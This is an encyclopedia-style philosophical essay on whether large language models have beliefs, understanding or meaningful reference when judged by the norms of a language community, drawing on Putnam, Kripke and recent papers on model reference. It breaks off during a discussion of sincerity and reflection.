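# Whether language models have beliefs or understanding when judged by the norms of a language community

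## What does it mean to judge a model's beliefs by the norms of a language community?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce sentences that read as statements about the world. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether the models have any beliefs or understanding. One approach starts from how people attribute beliefs to one another. When a neighbour says "the bus is late" and seems to be in earnest, people credit her with that belief without inspecting her brain. English speakers share standards for what the sentence means and when it is correct to use it, and these standards are the community's norms. Judging a model by them means crediting it with the beliefs its English sentences express, provided it uses those sentences as English speakers do.

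### How developers make a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to estimate P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example "To be or not to", after which the network might give the highest probability to "be". During this stage, called pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually come next more probable, using a body of text and code that often contains trillions of words. To write, the model picks a probable token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer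 text.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues documents plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Posttraining turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample prompts with suitable replies, and then on replies that people have ranked, so that it favours answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. They also teach the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

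Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system trained to predict words only predicts words, and so believes nothing. The argument fails because posttraining optimises the network for other things, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, yet people have beliefs about subjects such as tax law. Rejecting the argument does not show that models have beliefs, and Millière and Buckner also warn that a model can succeed at a task by exploiting surface patterns in its training text.

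### Sentences, speakers and believers

In the sense philosophers use, to believe something is to take it to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it at the time. Believing, like intending, is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form of these attitudes as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a sentence expressing a proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that there is life on Alpha Centauri, and someone else might doubt or fear it. An attitude's content is what it represents to be so. Sentences have content too, and different sentences can share it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Galileo could have stated in Italian his belief that the earth moves, and an English speaker who says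 "the earth moves" today expresses the same belief.

A sentence can mean something different from what its speaker means by it. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) describe a doctor who wants a patient named Mary to have her medication at six. He glances at his watch, which stopped at four o'clock an hour ago, points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse medicates Jane at seven and can fairly claim to have followed instructions, because that is what the sentence meant on that occasion. The doctor meant that Mary should have her medication at six. His belief was about her, and he had no view about Jane's medication.

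People can also say things they don't believe, as when they lie, act or recite. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. G. E. Moore noticed this oddity in 1942. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual explanation, which is that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence takes back what the speaker conveyed by asserting the first. If a pupil reads "It is raining" off a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, the oddity disappears, because she is reading the words rather than asserting them. The act of asserting connects words to a belief, and a large part of the dispute about chatbots is whether their output amounts to assertion or is closer to reading from a worksheet.

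### The community-norm argument

Suppose a user asks a language model why rice takes so long to cook in a ski hut, and it writes, "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain." One can argue that the model believes this.

1. The model's sentences belong to a public language, and the norms of that language's community fix what they mean.
2. The model uses those sentences by those norms.
3. Among people, sincere use of a sentence by those norms licenses attributing the belief that the sentence expresses.
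4. Nothing relevant sets the model apart from people.
5. So the same practice licenses attributing the belief to the model.

The closest published argument to the community-norm argument is Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's, whose 2025 version Millière and Buckner summarise. Cappelen and Dever begin with acts. People consistently and literally say that a chatbot answered their question, and this practice gives some initial justification for thinking that it did. But answering makes sense as an act only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so the practice also gives some initial justification for thinking that the chatbot has those. The community-norm argument starts at an earlier step, with the sentences and the standards for using them.

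Premise 1 is well supported for people. In *Meaning and Reference*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) pointed out that someone can wear a gold ring and talk about gold without being able to tell gold from a fake, because they rely on other speakers who can. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, and concluded that the state of the whole community, rather than the individual speaker's state of mind, fixes what such words apply to. A model that can't test for gold is therefore no worse off in that respect than many people. But the ring-wearer belongs to the community and defers to it, using "gold" to mean whatever the experts mean. The test for premise 1 is whether a community's norms also fix what a model's words mean when it is unclear whether the model belongs to that community.

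The phrase "uses those sentences by those norms" in premise 2 is ambiguous. It may mean only that the model produces sentences where competent speakers would accept them, which fluent assistants do across a huge range of subjects. It may also mean that the model gets the sentences right because it grasps what they mean, which good output alone does not establish. Asking whether a model's own grasp of its words matches their public meaning is asking whether premise 2 is true in this second, more demanding sense. Experiments on a model's internal states bear directly on that question.

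Premise 3 accurately describes ordinary practice, but only under certain conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Galileo's assertion expresses his belief assuming "that he is sincere, understands what he says, and so forth". Philosophers who define belief by its typical causes and effects include a similar rule: believing something, in conditions that favour sincere expression, typically leads to asserting it. Premise 3 requires the reverse inference, from assertion to belief, which is safe only where few other causes would produce the same words. The sincerity condition is also a problem because to speak sincerely is, roughly, to say what one believes, so anyone who had already established that a model was sincere would not need the argument. A defender can reply that people presume each other sincere until they have evidence against it. Whether saying a sentence correctly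 shows that a model believes it therefore depends on whether that presumption extends to models.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which denies that there is a relevant difference between models and people. A model has never seen water or burned a finger on a kettle, and beliefs about water might require some such link. Its internal states might have little in common with a person's. It may also be unclear whether beliefs attributed to the model predict what it does next, or whether they would belong to the network or to the character that posttraining produced. Each of these could be a relevant difference, and tests of what goes on inside models help to decide which of them are real.

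### What believing the sentence would involve

A hiker who believes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain will conclude that beans need longer to cook there, and that turning up the flame won't help much because the water gets no hotter once it boils. If she also knows that lower air pressure is the cause, she can work out that a pressure cooker would solve the problem. She will pack extra fuel, agree when someone rephrases the belief, reject the claim that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, and explain to a novice why the pasta is still hard. If a thermometer in a boiling pot at 3,000 metres read 100 °C, she would be surprised and would probably suspect the thermometer.

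These norms follow the pattern that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for belief in general: assenting to the proposition, accepting what it implies, relying on it in plans, and showing surprise if it turns out false. No single one of these is required, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on her other beliefs and desires. For example, a hiker who plans to eat only cold food won't pack cooking fuel, whatever she believes about the boiling point of water.

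Philosophers disagree about how the pattern relates to the belief. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in these ways. Interpretationists, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. Representationalists also require a representation with the right content, stored inside the system, which it uses when it reasons and plans. The encyclopedia illustrates the disagreement with Rudolfo, an alien who steps off a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Most people would say, without asking what is in his head, that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist can agree that his behaviour is excellent evidence of belief but insist that it could mislead.

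A chatbot can show the inferring and saying parts of the hiker's pattern in text. It can show less of the doing part, though an assistant that plans a trek can still add fuel to the packing list or leave it off.

### Wide and narrow content

Even if the model has some belief when it writes the mountain sentence, there is a question of what the belief is about. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Its people even speak English. But the liquid they call "water", which fills their lakes, falls as rain and quenches their thirst, is not H₂O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. Now go back to 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, and take two typical speakers, Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, who are duplicates down to their feelings and interior monologue. When Oscar₁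 says "water", Putnam argues, the word applies to H₂O, and when Oscar₂ says it, it applies to XYZ. Nothing in their heads makes the difference. Putnam was writing about words, but other philosophers extended the argument to beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* recounts: Oscar₁ believes that water is wet, and Oscar₂, who has never encountered water, does not. Content that depends in this way on the thinker's surroundings is wide content, and externalism is the view that meaning or mental content depends partly on facts outside the head. The surroundings can be social as well as physical, as in Tyler Burge's case of a patient who misuses the word "arthritis". (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars could not strictly be duplicates. Putnam's parallel case, in which aluminium and molybdenum change places, avoids the problem.)

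Narrow content is content fixed entirely by the thinker's internal state, so any exact duplicate of the thinker must share it. The encyclopedia compares it to the shape of a penny, which a duplicate penny would have to share, unlike the penny's being in someone's pocket. Both Oscars expect the clear stuff in the pot to boil sooner up a mountain, and both leave the beans on longer. Defenders of narrow content say that shared content explains this shared behaviour. Philosophers dispute whether any such content exists. Burge and Robert Stalnaker are sceptical of its usefulness, Gabriel Segal holds that ordinary content was narrow all along, and others hold that many beliefs have both narrow content and content that depends on the thinker's surroundings. The worry about narrow content in a language model is that the model could print the same sentence about boiling up a mountain from internal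 states that encode something about pressure and heat, or from states that encode only which words tend to follow "boils" near "mountain".

### Meaningful, understood, believed

Arguments about chatbots often fail to separate three claims: that the output is meaningful, that the model understands it, and that the model believes it. If a sign in the ski hut carried the mountain sentence, the sign would be meaningful and true, but nobody would say it understood anything. Stone and Stojnić defend only the first claim for chatbots. They argue that meaning is "a low bar" that requires no mental states, and they leave aside whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it outputs that sentence. They add that critics of chatbots also need the output to be meaningful, because a fabricated quotation is false only if it means something. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are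 Meaningless* (2025) disputes even this first claim. It argues that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, perhaps very slight ones that the speaker could not put into words, and that models have no such intentions.

Understanding requires more, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the field "remains deeply divided" on whether models have it. One reason is that a single experiment can produce evidence for both sides. Zheng and colleagues gave 12 models Moorean sentences built from 200 propositions. The models mostly ranked them as people do, as odder than ordinary sentences but less bad than contradictions. When the speaker was reading from a worksheet instead of asserting, acceptance of the Moorean sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences. These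 results suggest that the models grasp what assertion involves. The researchers then described someone who disbelieves a proposition despite having evidence that shows it is true. When asked what they would say in that person's position, the models would only deny the proposition, yet when asked who might utter the Moorean sentence, they included that person. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". Some models named Moore in most of their written reasoning, which suggests they were recalling the textbook case.

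Understanding a sentence is different from believing it. A person can believe something with only a shallow understanding of it. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still have believed that an elm had fallen on his garage. A historian of astronomy, on the other hand, understands the sentence "the sun goes round the earth" without believing it. So a reader can accept that the model's mountain sentence is meaningful English, and even that the model understands it, and still reject the conclusion of the community-norm argument. If a user asks a model to play a flat-earther, it will produce correct, well-connected English sentences about the edge of the world, but few people would take those as a report of what it believes.

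## Do a community's norms fix what a model's words mean?

Among people, a community's norms determine what a word means even when individual speakers get it wrong. "Crepuscular" means "active at dawn and dusk" even though many English speakers don't know that. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, adds that a few people cannot change a phrase's meaning by misusing it, although a whole community can. "Beg the question" once meant only "assume a premise that is up for debate," but so many people used it to mean "raise the question" that it now means that too.

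Premise 1 of the community-norm argument extends this to models, so that when a chatbot prints an English sentence, the norms of English speakers fix what the sentence means. Most of the published debate concerns reference, the part of meaning that relates a word to what it stands for, as "Peano" stands for the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Names are a hard case for the premise because a system that has received only text has had no direct contact with the people named.

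### Ants, Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a picnic where ants crawling through the sand happen to trace out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, then texts the same sentence to someone at the picnic. Luke is wrong, since Kurt Gödel proved this. But his mistake is about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. The ants have made no mistake, because they haven't said anything. Any message a picnicker reads into their trail comes from the picnicker. The question is whether a language model that prints the sentence is more like Luke or the ants.

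Mandelkern and Linzen look for what separates Luke from the ants, in answer to the argument that a language model is like the ants because it has only ever received strings of symbols, whose shapes and order don't determine what they stand for. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a very short article consisting of that one false sentence. He has no experience of Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. The only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel, so if his beliefs fixed what his word referred to, "Peano" in his message would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. He might also guess that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", but even if both logicians had gone by other names and received their present ones from later writers, Luke would still be talking about Peano.

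Luke, unlike the ants, is connected to the word's history. He picked up "Peano" from a community whose use of it leads back, writer by writer, to Peano himself. In the standard picture of such histories, which the philosopher Saul Kripke gave in work first published in 1972, somebody names a thing in a sort of baptism and other people pass the name on. The community's present members also matter. Suppose Putnam's speaker, who can't tell elms from beeches, points at an elm and says, "This is a beech." Listeners would take her to have said something false, which is possible only if her word "beech" already refers to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this partly by the word's history and partly by her deference to experts.

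The text used to train a model also has a history, because people wrote it and used "Peano" to talk about Peano. If a model learns from the same line that Luke read and then prints the false sentence, its lack of experience and correct beliefs can't prevent it from referring to Peano, because Luke lacked them too. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the answer depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, which they do not claim to have settled. They see chatbots' ordinary ways of talking and interacting as a reason to think they belong. Someone might require members to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but language models are well placed to learn such connections between words.

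They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, through which he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and, eventually, the sentence about Peano. Most people would say that Izzy has joined the community and is referring to Peano. His case is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human brain and wants to get out. A critic who thinks models fall short because they have no wants or intentions can still agree that Izzy refers to Peano.

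Community membership is also a loose criterion. Mandelkern and Linzen use "speech community" in an idealised sense, and they accept that a model may belong to many communities at once because its training text is varied. Some of its words might then have no single definite reference. They add that the same is true of people, to a lesser degree.

### Photocopies and word samplers

Words can keep their meaning without their producer belonging to any community. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald work out what a machine could do with language if it had no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name refers to the poet. It still does in a printed copy of the biography, and in a photocopy of that page that nobody meant to make. Lederman and Mahowald say that the biographer's words have basic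 meaning, which by their definition only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The photocopy's words have derivative meaning, which comes from the biographer's words.

Unlike a photocopier, a language model produces much text that is new. To see whether new text can inherit meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider some much simpler machines. One picks single words at random from a body of text and copies them out. Each word keeps its reference, just as it would on a photocopy, but the strings are nearly always gibberish. Very occasionally the machine will produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but they judge that even this string means nothing as a whole, because it is an accident, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence.

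The other extreme is a machine that chooses each word by looking at the previous 999. In practice it copies long passages from its source, so its sentences keep their meaning, as photocopied sentences do. A machine that looks back only one word is harder to judge. It can write "Shakespeare wrote plays", because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote", but only "wrote" connects "Shakespeare" to "plays". Lederman and Mahowald think its longer sentences probably have no meaning as wholes.

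They then describe a machine that takes in a sentence, finds the names and replaces them with other names drawn at random. From the Shakespeare sentence it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". That is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it before, but it is a meaningful sentence. The machine reliably carries over the grammatical structure of what it receives, and this holds the inherited words together. Lederman and Mahowald call this causal sensitivity to a feature of the source text, and they offer a rough test for it. For some property P:

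1. If the training text had P, would the machine reliably produce text that has P?
2. If the training text lacked P, would the machine reliably produce text that lacks P?

Grammaticality can't be the property that matters in general, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility instead. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Language models seem to pass both parts of the test, since they nearly always write intelligible text after training on ordinary text and would write gibberish after training on gibberish. Factual errors don't count against them, because "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is still intelligible.

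On this account, when a model writes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the sentence means what it would mean in a guidebook, even if no one has written that sentence before. The account depends on judgments about cases. The test is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the one-word-back machine does write meaningful sentences, or that the large model doesn't, and Lederman and Mahowald say that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal sensitivity. The account also has trouble with names that a model coins for new things, because those names have no earlier use to inherit a meaning from. But for the words a model shares with its training text, the account supports premise 1 without assuming anything about the model's mind.

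### Theories of words and theories of minds

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that much of the debate has started from the wrong kind of theory. Philosophers have asked how inner states, such as memories or visual experiences, come to be about something, and then checked whether a model's inner states qualify. Grindrod considers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's version the most sophisticated. It requires that information about a thing reach the system, which happens through the training text, and that the system have acquired a function that involves the world, as a frog's evolution gave it the function of catching flies.

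The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining teaches a model only to predict words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that posttraining can supply the missing function, for example when people rate answers for truth. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal step could determine whether a model's words mean anything, given how well GPT-3 wrote before any posttraining. Posttraining is less marginal now, since today's assistants learn from it to reason at length before they answer. But base models still produce fluent text without it, and it would be strange if none of that text meant anything.

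Grindrod instead starts from theories of linguistic meaning, which explain how an utterance comes to count as a use of words in an existing language. Someone who uses an existing language can rely on what earlier speakers have done. Grindrod draws here on Emma Borg's 2008 discussion of Paul Grice, who held that the meaning of words comes ultimately from speakers' intentions. Borg pointed out that this could be true of how conventions begin without being true of every later use. A speaker first intends a sign to have a certain meaning, other people pick up the practice, and a convention forms. Later users can then follow the convention and inherit the meaning without repeating the original intention.

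Grindrod then applies two theories of this type. Gareth Evans (1982) held that each name comes with a naming practice, a body of information that the community associates with the bearer. Producers can deal with the bearer directly and add to the information, while consumers only draw on it, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". A language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. Grindrod argues that models have clearly absorbed the information, since they can answer questions about a name's bearer and rephrase or expand the answers. Even models without special training can do well at recognising that "Barbara" names a person and "NHS" an organisation.

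According to Ruth Millikan, people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, tend to give hearers true beliefs. A new instance of a word belongs to the word's lineage, and has its meaning, if that usefulness helps to explain why the instance appeared. A word's usefulness does not help to explain the ants' trail, but Grindrod argues that it does help to explain a model's output, because the patterns a model has learned reflect the purposes for which people used the words.

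Neither theory supports the premise as it stands. Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, and Grindrod has to drop that requirement. The consumer picture also supports sceptics on one point. If models are only ever consumers, their words refer because other people are in contact with the things the words stand for.

### Does it take an intention to keep a word's reference?

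Kripke's account of how names pass from one speaker to another has a condition that a model may not satisfy. He held that anyone who picks up a name from someone else must, at that point, intend to keep its reference unchanged. He required this because a causal link to earlier speakers isn't enough to preserve reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark acquired the word from people who were talking about the emperor, but she uses it to refer to the aardvark.

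Mandelkern and Linzen consider two versions of this requirement. On the thick version, a speaker's word refers to whoever fits the beliefs she has in mind. Luke's case rules that out, because the person who fits his belief is Gödel. On the thin version, the speaker need only intend her word to refer to whatever its history in her community makes it refer to. Very few people consciously think this, so the intention would have to be implicit, the kind one could ascribe to a small child who uses names successfully but can't talk about reference. Luke has this intention and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it. They warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

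Steffen Koch argues that the names models use refer even without the intention. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* assumes that models have no mental states, at least in the human sense. People can keep using a name for the same thing or give it to something else, so a chain of speakers needs something to keep their use consistent. A model doesn't have this choice, because its developers built it to keep using words as they are used in the training text. Koch argues, and repeats in reply to Green, that this design provides the continuity that an intention provides in people. *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* adds that even people need the intention only when they first learn a name. After that, they just need to have no contrary intention.

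Green doubts both claims. If a speaker chatted about Barack Obama and then said she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, her listeners would wonder whether she had referred to him at all. Green also argues that models don't use words in "just the same way" as their sources. They build statistical representations of words, which people may not do, and they can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch replies that he was describing what developers built models to do with words, not how the models do it. He adds that someone who couldn't apologise or issue warnings could still use proper names.

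The word "design" raises a further difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald imagine two teams that build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text, but Koch's account seems to imply this if "design" means the developers' purposes. The account does better if "design" means what the trained system reliably does with words. It then treats the two models alike and ends up close to Lederman and Mahowald's causal sensitivity.

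Green agrees with Koch that a model's names refer, but for a different reason. The philosopher J. L. Austin defined a phatic act as uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb, and the words still mean that the dog barks. Since models are plainly sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their words have their usual meaning too. Koch objects that phatic acts require intentions. If a fluent speaker's cough sounds like "go", she hasn't used the English word, because she didn't intend to. But Green could explain the cough without mentioning intentions, because the speaker's knowledge of grammar played no part in producing it, whereas a model's sensitivity to grammar plays a large part in producing its sentences.

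Jessica Pepp also defends reference without intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* groups Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, with Lederman and Mahowald as holding that a model's output has derived meaning in the way a copy does. In her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguished two sources of meaning. "Subjectivist" meaning comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words. "Consumerist" meaning comes from the language itself, whatever its users think. On her account, human language has both and a model's output has only the second, which explains why people find the output different from human speech without making its meaning an illusion. Unlike Koch, Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names join human chains of communication, but still holds that its outputs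 can have meaning and truth-value.

Kripke's requirement covers cases where people take an existing name and use it for something new. That is a good reason to require an intention from speakers who join a naming practice, but it gives little reason to deny that a name on a photocopy refers. A defender of premise 1 can say the same about a name in a model's output.

### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

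In *Language Models and Externalism*, Gary Ostertag objects that a word's history can't explain its reference, even in the case that made such histories famous. He calls the view that history alone is enough "naïve externalism". He accepts that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse this view, but thinks their optimism about models depends on it.

His argument uses a theory of explanation on which every "why" question asks why one thing happened rather than another. For example, paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. Suppose John has paresis and two acquaintances, José and Maryan, don't. John has it and they don't because he had untreated syphilis and they did not. This doesn't fully explain John's illness, since most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, but it does explain the difference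 between him and the other two.

The history of the word "water" on Earth explains why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the lookalike liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth. H₂O was there when people on Earth acquired and used the word, and XYZ wasn't. But that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present whenever people used the word for H₂O.

Ostertag tries several repairs on the naïve externalist's behalf. Saying that the word "water" "traces back" to H₂O doesn't help, because it also traces back to oxygen. An original naming ceremony beside a lake would have the same problem. The community can't solve it by deferring to itself. Deferring to chemists, who say "water" when H₂O is present, doesn't help either, because oxygen is present then too. Another possible repair is that chemists use the word only for pure samples of H₂O and never for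 pure samples of oxygen, but chemists also call drinking water "water", and it isn't pure.

The last repair counts only what chemists say in scientific exchanges. Ordinary speakers would then have to defer to how chemists use "water" in scientific remarks and ignore how they use it when asking for a drink. How speakers manage this is hard to explain in a theory that no longer appeals to beliefs and abilities. The philosopher Michael Weisberg has also noted that chemists' usage varies even in the laboratory. A chemist who wants more water for a warm bath will accept any ordinary sample, while one running an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes (versions of an element with different atomic masses) means something stricter by the word.

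One could deny that every "why" question involves a contrast. Ostertag replies that the historical answer would still explain very little once everyone knows that the word's history also includes oxygen. He seems right that history alone doesn't fix what "water" refers to. But this problem concerns how the word got its reference in English, and it would exist without language models. Premise 1 concerns whether a word that already refers to H₂O still does so when a model prints it. In a photocopied chemistry textbook, "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Whatever fixed the word's reference among English speakers also fixes it in the photocopy, with no contribution from the photocopier.

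Ostertag can reply, following Kripke, that a speaker inherits a word's reference only by intending to preserve it. He accepts that models' outputs could in principle refer if models can have intentions to refer or if reference doesn't require deference, but he has doubts about both conditions.

### Which bat?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* also uses intentions to explain which meaning an ambiguous word has. For example, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in the window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to mean the sports kind. The paper suggests that most people would still judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention determined which meaning "bat" had, even though her listeners' interpretation was more sensible. When something without intentions produces the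 same sentence, nothing determines which meaning "bat" has.

The paper extends this to all words. "Boot" means footwear in Canada and can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, so a speaker's intention has to determine which variety of English they are using. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something also has to determine that the language is English. The paper argues that implicit attitudes are enough for this in people. Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and her intention consists in one of those concepts having led her to speak.

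A model supposedly has nothing comparable. Its tokens often cut across the units that carry meaning, and "bat" receives the same numerical code whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. The same type of network can also process brain scans or protein data, and it cannot identify which of these its numbers represent.

The claim about the code is true only of the model's starting point. In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, each word begins with a fixed list of numbers. As Grindrod explains, the network then replaces that list with new ones that depend on the surrounding words, which lets it treat the "bank" of a river differently from a bank that lends money. This doesn't prove that a model has intentions, but it removes one of the paper's reasons for thinking that nothing inside a model could tell the two bats apart. The more general argument,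 which describes the machinery and finds no intention in it, also has a problem. In the blog post *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea points out that a description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, even though people have them.

An ambiguous sentence is also far from meaningless, unlike a trail left by ants. Green considers a model whose training text mentions both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis the shipping magnate. If the model prints "Aristotle" in a sentence about the doctrine of the four causes, the context indicates the philosopher. In other sentences there may be no fact about which man the name refers to, but people also sometimes speak ambiguously without noticing.

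The paper uses a related example against a theory by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, which holds that a name in a model's output refers to the main source of the information the model associates with that name. If that source is a famous boxer called Muhammad, then on this theory a chatbot that tells a different Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a problem for a theory that bases reference only on training. But the chatbot got the customer's name from the conversation or the bank's records, and these are a more natural basis for deciding whom the name refers to.

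The paper's case is strong where meaning depends on the speaker's situation. For example, whether "Malik is quite tall" is true depends on whether he is being compared with five-year-olds or with people in general. Baggio and Murphy similarly object that Mandelkern and Linzen's account fits only a narrow class of expressions that excludes "I" and "here". Some philosophers deny that a speaker's intentions settle what a word like "that" refers to, but Grindrod admits that they usually appeal instead to things like pointing or tone of voice, and a model has little access to those. Knowing a community's norms for using "that" is not enough to know what it refers to on a given occasion.

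Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. According to the paper, "bat" has no meaning of its own in this reply. Readers give it "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it, and they learn something true as a result. On its account, photocopies have real meaning because copying preserves what the original author meant, but language models don't preserve meaning in this way.

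To show this, the paper describes an imaginary community whose language has exactly the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If the statistical patterns in its texts were also the same, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and produce the same strings. The paper concludes that a model's output is sensitive to those patterns and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks from a page in either language, and each copy would mean what its original meant. The example also leaves the training text intelligible to the people who wrote it, so it does not address the second part of Lederman and Mahowald's test, which concerns what happens when the training text is unintelligible.

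### What the words mean and what the model means

A speaker can refer to one thing while their words refer to another. The doctor with the stopped watch was talking about Mary, but his word "she" referred to Jane. Nearly all the favourable conclusions about models concern the words. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch and Green, set aside whether a model itself refers, and Lederman and Mahowald's account of derivative meaning assumes that there is no agent to refer. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) complained that Mandelkern and Linzen often move "without comment" between whether a model's words refer and whether the model does. An agent may need beliefs and desires to refer, whereas a photocopier can produce words that refer without having either.

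Grindrod goes a little further than the others by arguing that a model uses words meaningfully, in a sense that doesn't reduce to copying. Like them, though, he doesn't credit the model with communicative intentions. Kripke's requirement was about people who take up a name and use it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* is unusual because it denies that the words have meaning, as well as that the model has intentions.

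Premise 1, read as a claim about words, is well supported for names and for ordinary vocabulary such as "water" and "boils". It is less secure for words like "that" and "tall", which depend on who is speaking and where. But the premise is also true of the words a photocopier prints, and nobody credits a photocopier with beliefs about what it copies. The later premises of the community-norm argument are about a speaker who uses a sentence sincerely, so they require the model itself to mean something by "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain". The case for derivative meaning is meant to leave open whether it does.

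## Does saying a sentence correctly show that the model believes it?

When a model writes "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain", the sentence can mean the same thing as it does in a guidebook. A photocopy of the guidebook page would also have that meaning, so meaning alone doesn't show a belief. According to premise 2 of the community-norm argument, the model follows the norms of English speakers in using the sentence. According to premise 3, when people sincerely use a sentence that way, others may credit them with the belief it expresses.

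Saul Kripke turned this everyday inference into the disquotation principle in "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979). If a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, she believes what it says. The name refers to dropping the quotation marks. For example, if a hiker assents to "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain", she believes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Kripke restricted the principle to sentences without ambiguous words or words such as "I". The conditions "normal", "on reflection" and "sincerely" exclude people whose assent would mislead.

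### Normal, reflective and sincere

For Kripke, a normal speaker uses the words in the standard way and so means by the sentence what other speakers mean by it. Someone who thought "boils" meant "freezes" might reject the mountain sentence while knowing all about altitude and cooking. Her friends would soon notice the mistake, perhaps when she said that a frozen pond had boiled. A current model would easily pass this kind of check. But people who pass it also mean what other speakers mean, and Kripke had no reason to consider speakers who might pass without doing so. The demanding reading of premise 2 requires that a model that passes also means what other speakers mean, and more conversation of the same kind won't settle whether it does.

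The reflection condition excludes slips and momentary confusion. Many models can reason in writing before they answer, and this changes their answers. In the study of Moore's paradox by Zheng and colleagues, turning reasoning on made every family of models less accepting of sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Reflection should also make an answer more stable. If a model assents to the mountain sentence, drops it when the user writes "Are you sure?" and assents again in a new conversation, it is unclear which answer to treat as its considered one, as it would be for a person who wavered like that.

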